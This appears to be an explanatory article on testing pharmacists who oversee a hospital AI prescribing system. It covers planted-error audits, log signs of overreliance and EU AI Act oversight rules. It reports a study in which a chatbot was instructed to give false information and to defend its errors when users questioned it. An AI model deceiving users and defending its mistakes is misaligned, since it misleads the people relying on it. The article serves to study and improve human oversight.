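People can miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is one reason to test overseers at work. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern in 125 newly trained American airport screeners who searched simulated bags. The screeners got better at finding rare threats after a short session in which half of the bags contained a threat and they got feedback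 on each bag.

Looking for a knife in a picture is different from noticing that a recommendation ignores a patient's falls, so the effect on pharmacists could be larger or smaller. But if there is any such effect, planting errors to test how often pharmacists catch them can change how often they do. If a hospital adds ten errors to every thousand recommendations that already contain 20, errors become 50% more common, and the pharmacists may become more alert.

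The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a catch rate of about 30%, and a 95% chance of being within 10 points of the true rate, the number is:

planted errors = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

About 80 planted errors are therefore enough, while an estimate within 5 points would take more than 300. If the hospital plants one error in every hundred recommendations, 80 errors require 8,000 recommendations. A pharmacist who checks forty a day would need 200 working days, but a team of ten would need 20. Each pharmacist would see only about eight errors, so the result would describe the team as a whole.

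The hospital needs a separate estimate for each type of task, and the planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. A dose that is ten times too high is easy to plant, and pharmacists will probably catch most of those errors. A recommendation in which every fact is correct but the conclusion is bad for the patient is harder to write. If the hospital plants only wrong doses, it will overestimate how well its pharmacists catch bad judgment.

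Planted errors don't measure how many good recommendations the pharmacists reject. A specialist can estimate this by reviewing a random sample of rejections without knowing which recommendations contained planted errors. The hospital should also tell pharmacists that it plants errors and show them the results soon afterwards, so that the test gives them practice at recognizing failures.

### Signs of overreliance in activity logs

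Testing overseers with planted errors takes weeks to produce results, but a log of their on-screen actions is available immediately. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people at two universities. Participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They used a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give false information in each task.

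Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by how far the false information affected people's final work, then grouped similar stretches of activity. They found five patterns:

- **Copying and pasting:** While planning the trip, people who overrelied more pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who overrelied less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- **Reading the task:** People who overrelied less often began by reading the article or the trip instructions carefully.
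- **Going back to the chatbot:** In the ranking task, people who overrelied more returned to the chatbot's answer for each item. Others read the answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing:** In the article task, people who overrelied less corrected particular words and phrases, while others moved large blocks of text.
- **Hesitating:** Nine people in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot about its answer and then accepted it anyway.

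The last pattern is worrying because the people involved seem to have noticed that something might be wrong, but they took their doubts to the chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to defend its errors. A pharmacist who asks a model "Are you sure?" may feel that they have checked its recommendation, but a second answer from the same model is not an independent check.

These patterns are all correlations, and each appeared in only one or two tasks. Fast copying may reflect time pressure or boredom, since participants had only 15 minutes per task. Liu and colleagues say they don't have enough data to predict who will rely too much on the AI. Every task also contained false information, so we can't tell from the logs whether the careful participants would have rejected good answers too.

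A hospital could still use logs to choose which approvals to review. If a pharmacist approves recommendations about frail patients within five seconds, without opening the chart, a supervisor has good reason to check some of those approvals. The speed alone doesn't show that any of them were wrong, and punishing fast approvals might only teach pharmacists to wait before clicking.

### What the EU AI Act requires

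Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, which the text calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

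These requirements do not apply yet because the European Union postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A prescribing system that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

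Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require them to catch any particular share of errors. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the trained physicians still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations. The article also warns about relying too much on AI but not about relying too little. An organization could therefore comply by giving its overseers a course that made them more suspicious of AI and made their decisions worse.

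Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act neglects design and context as causes of automation bias because it focuses on providers. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how much time a pharmacist has for each chart.

It is also unclear how anyone will test compliance with oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and that the system has a stop button. This is easy to check, but an oversight arrangement could pass without catching a single error. The second approach is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and override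 bad outputs, for example by planting errors. This takes time and people who know how to run such studies.

Official technical standards could settle some of these questions, but most are unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers how providers manage quality.

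### When to repeat the test

A test result applies to one version of a system, one set of tasks and one group of overseers. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that it is still unclear how often organizations should test again, and whether a system update or a change of personnel should trigger it. The reasons for repeating the test differ, and so does the amount of work:

- **After a model update:** The tester first runs the new version alone on the marked cases, which takes no staff time. If its accuracy or its typical errors have changed on any type of task, the tester repeats the comparison with overseers for that type.
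- **When the system takes on a new type of task:** The tester needs all three results for that task, because good oversight of drug interactions says little about oversight of recommendations for frail patients.
- **After a change of staff:** The model's own results still hold, but the tester has to measure the new overseers alone and with the model. A team that loses its specialist in the care of older people may catch far fewer bad recommendations, even if everyone who remains has passed the same course.

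A hospital should also keep planting a few errors when nothing obvious has changed. Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and pharmacists may slowly stop reading recommendations that have been right for months.
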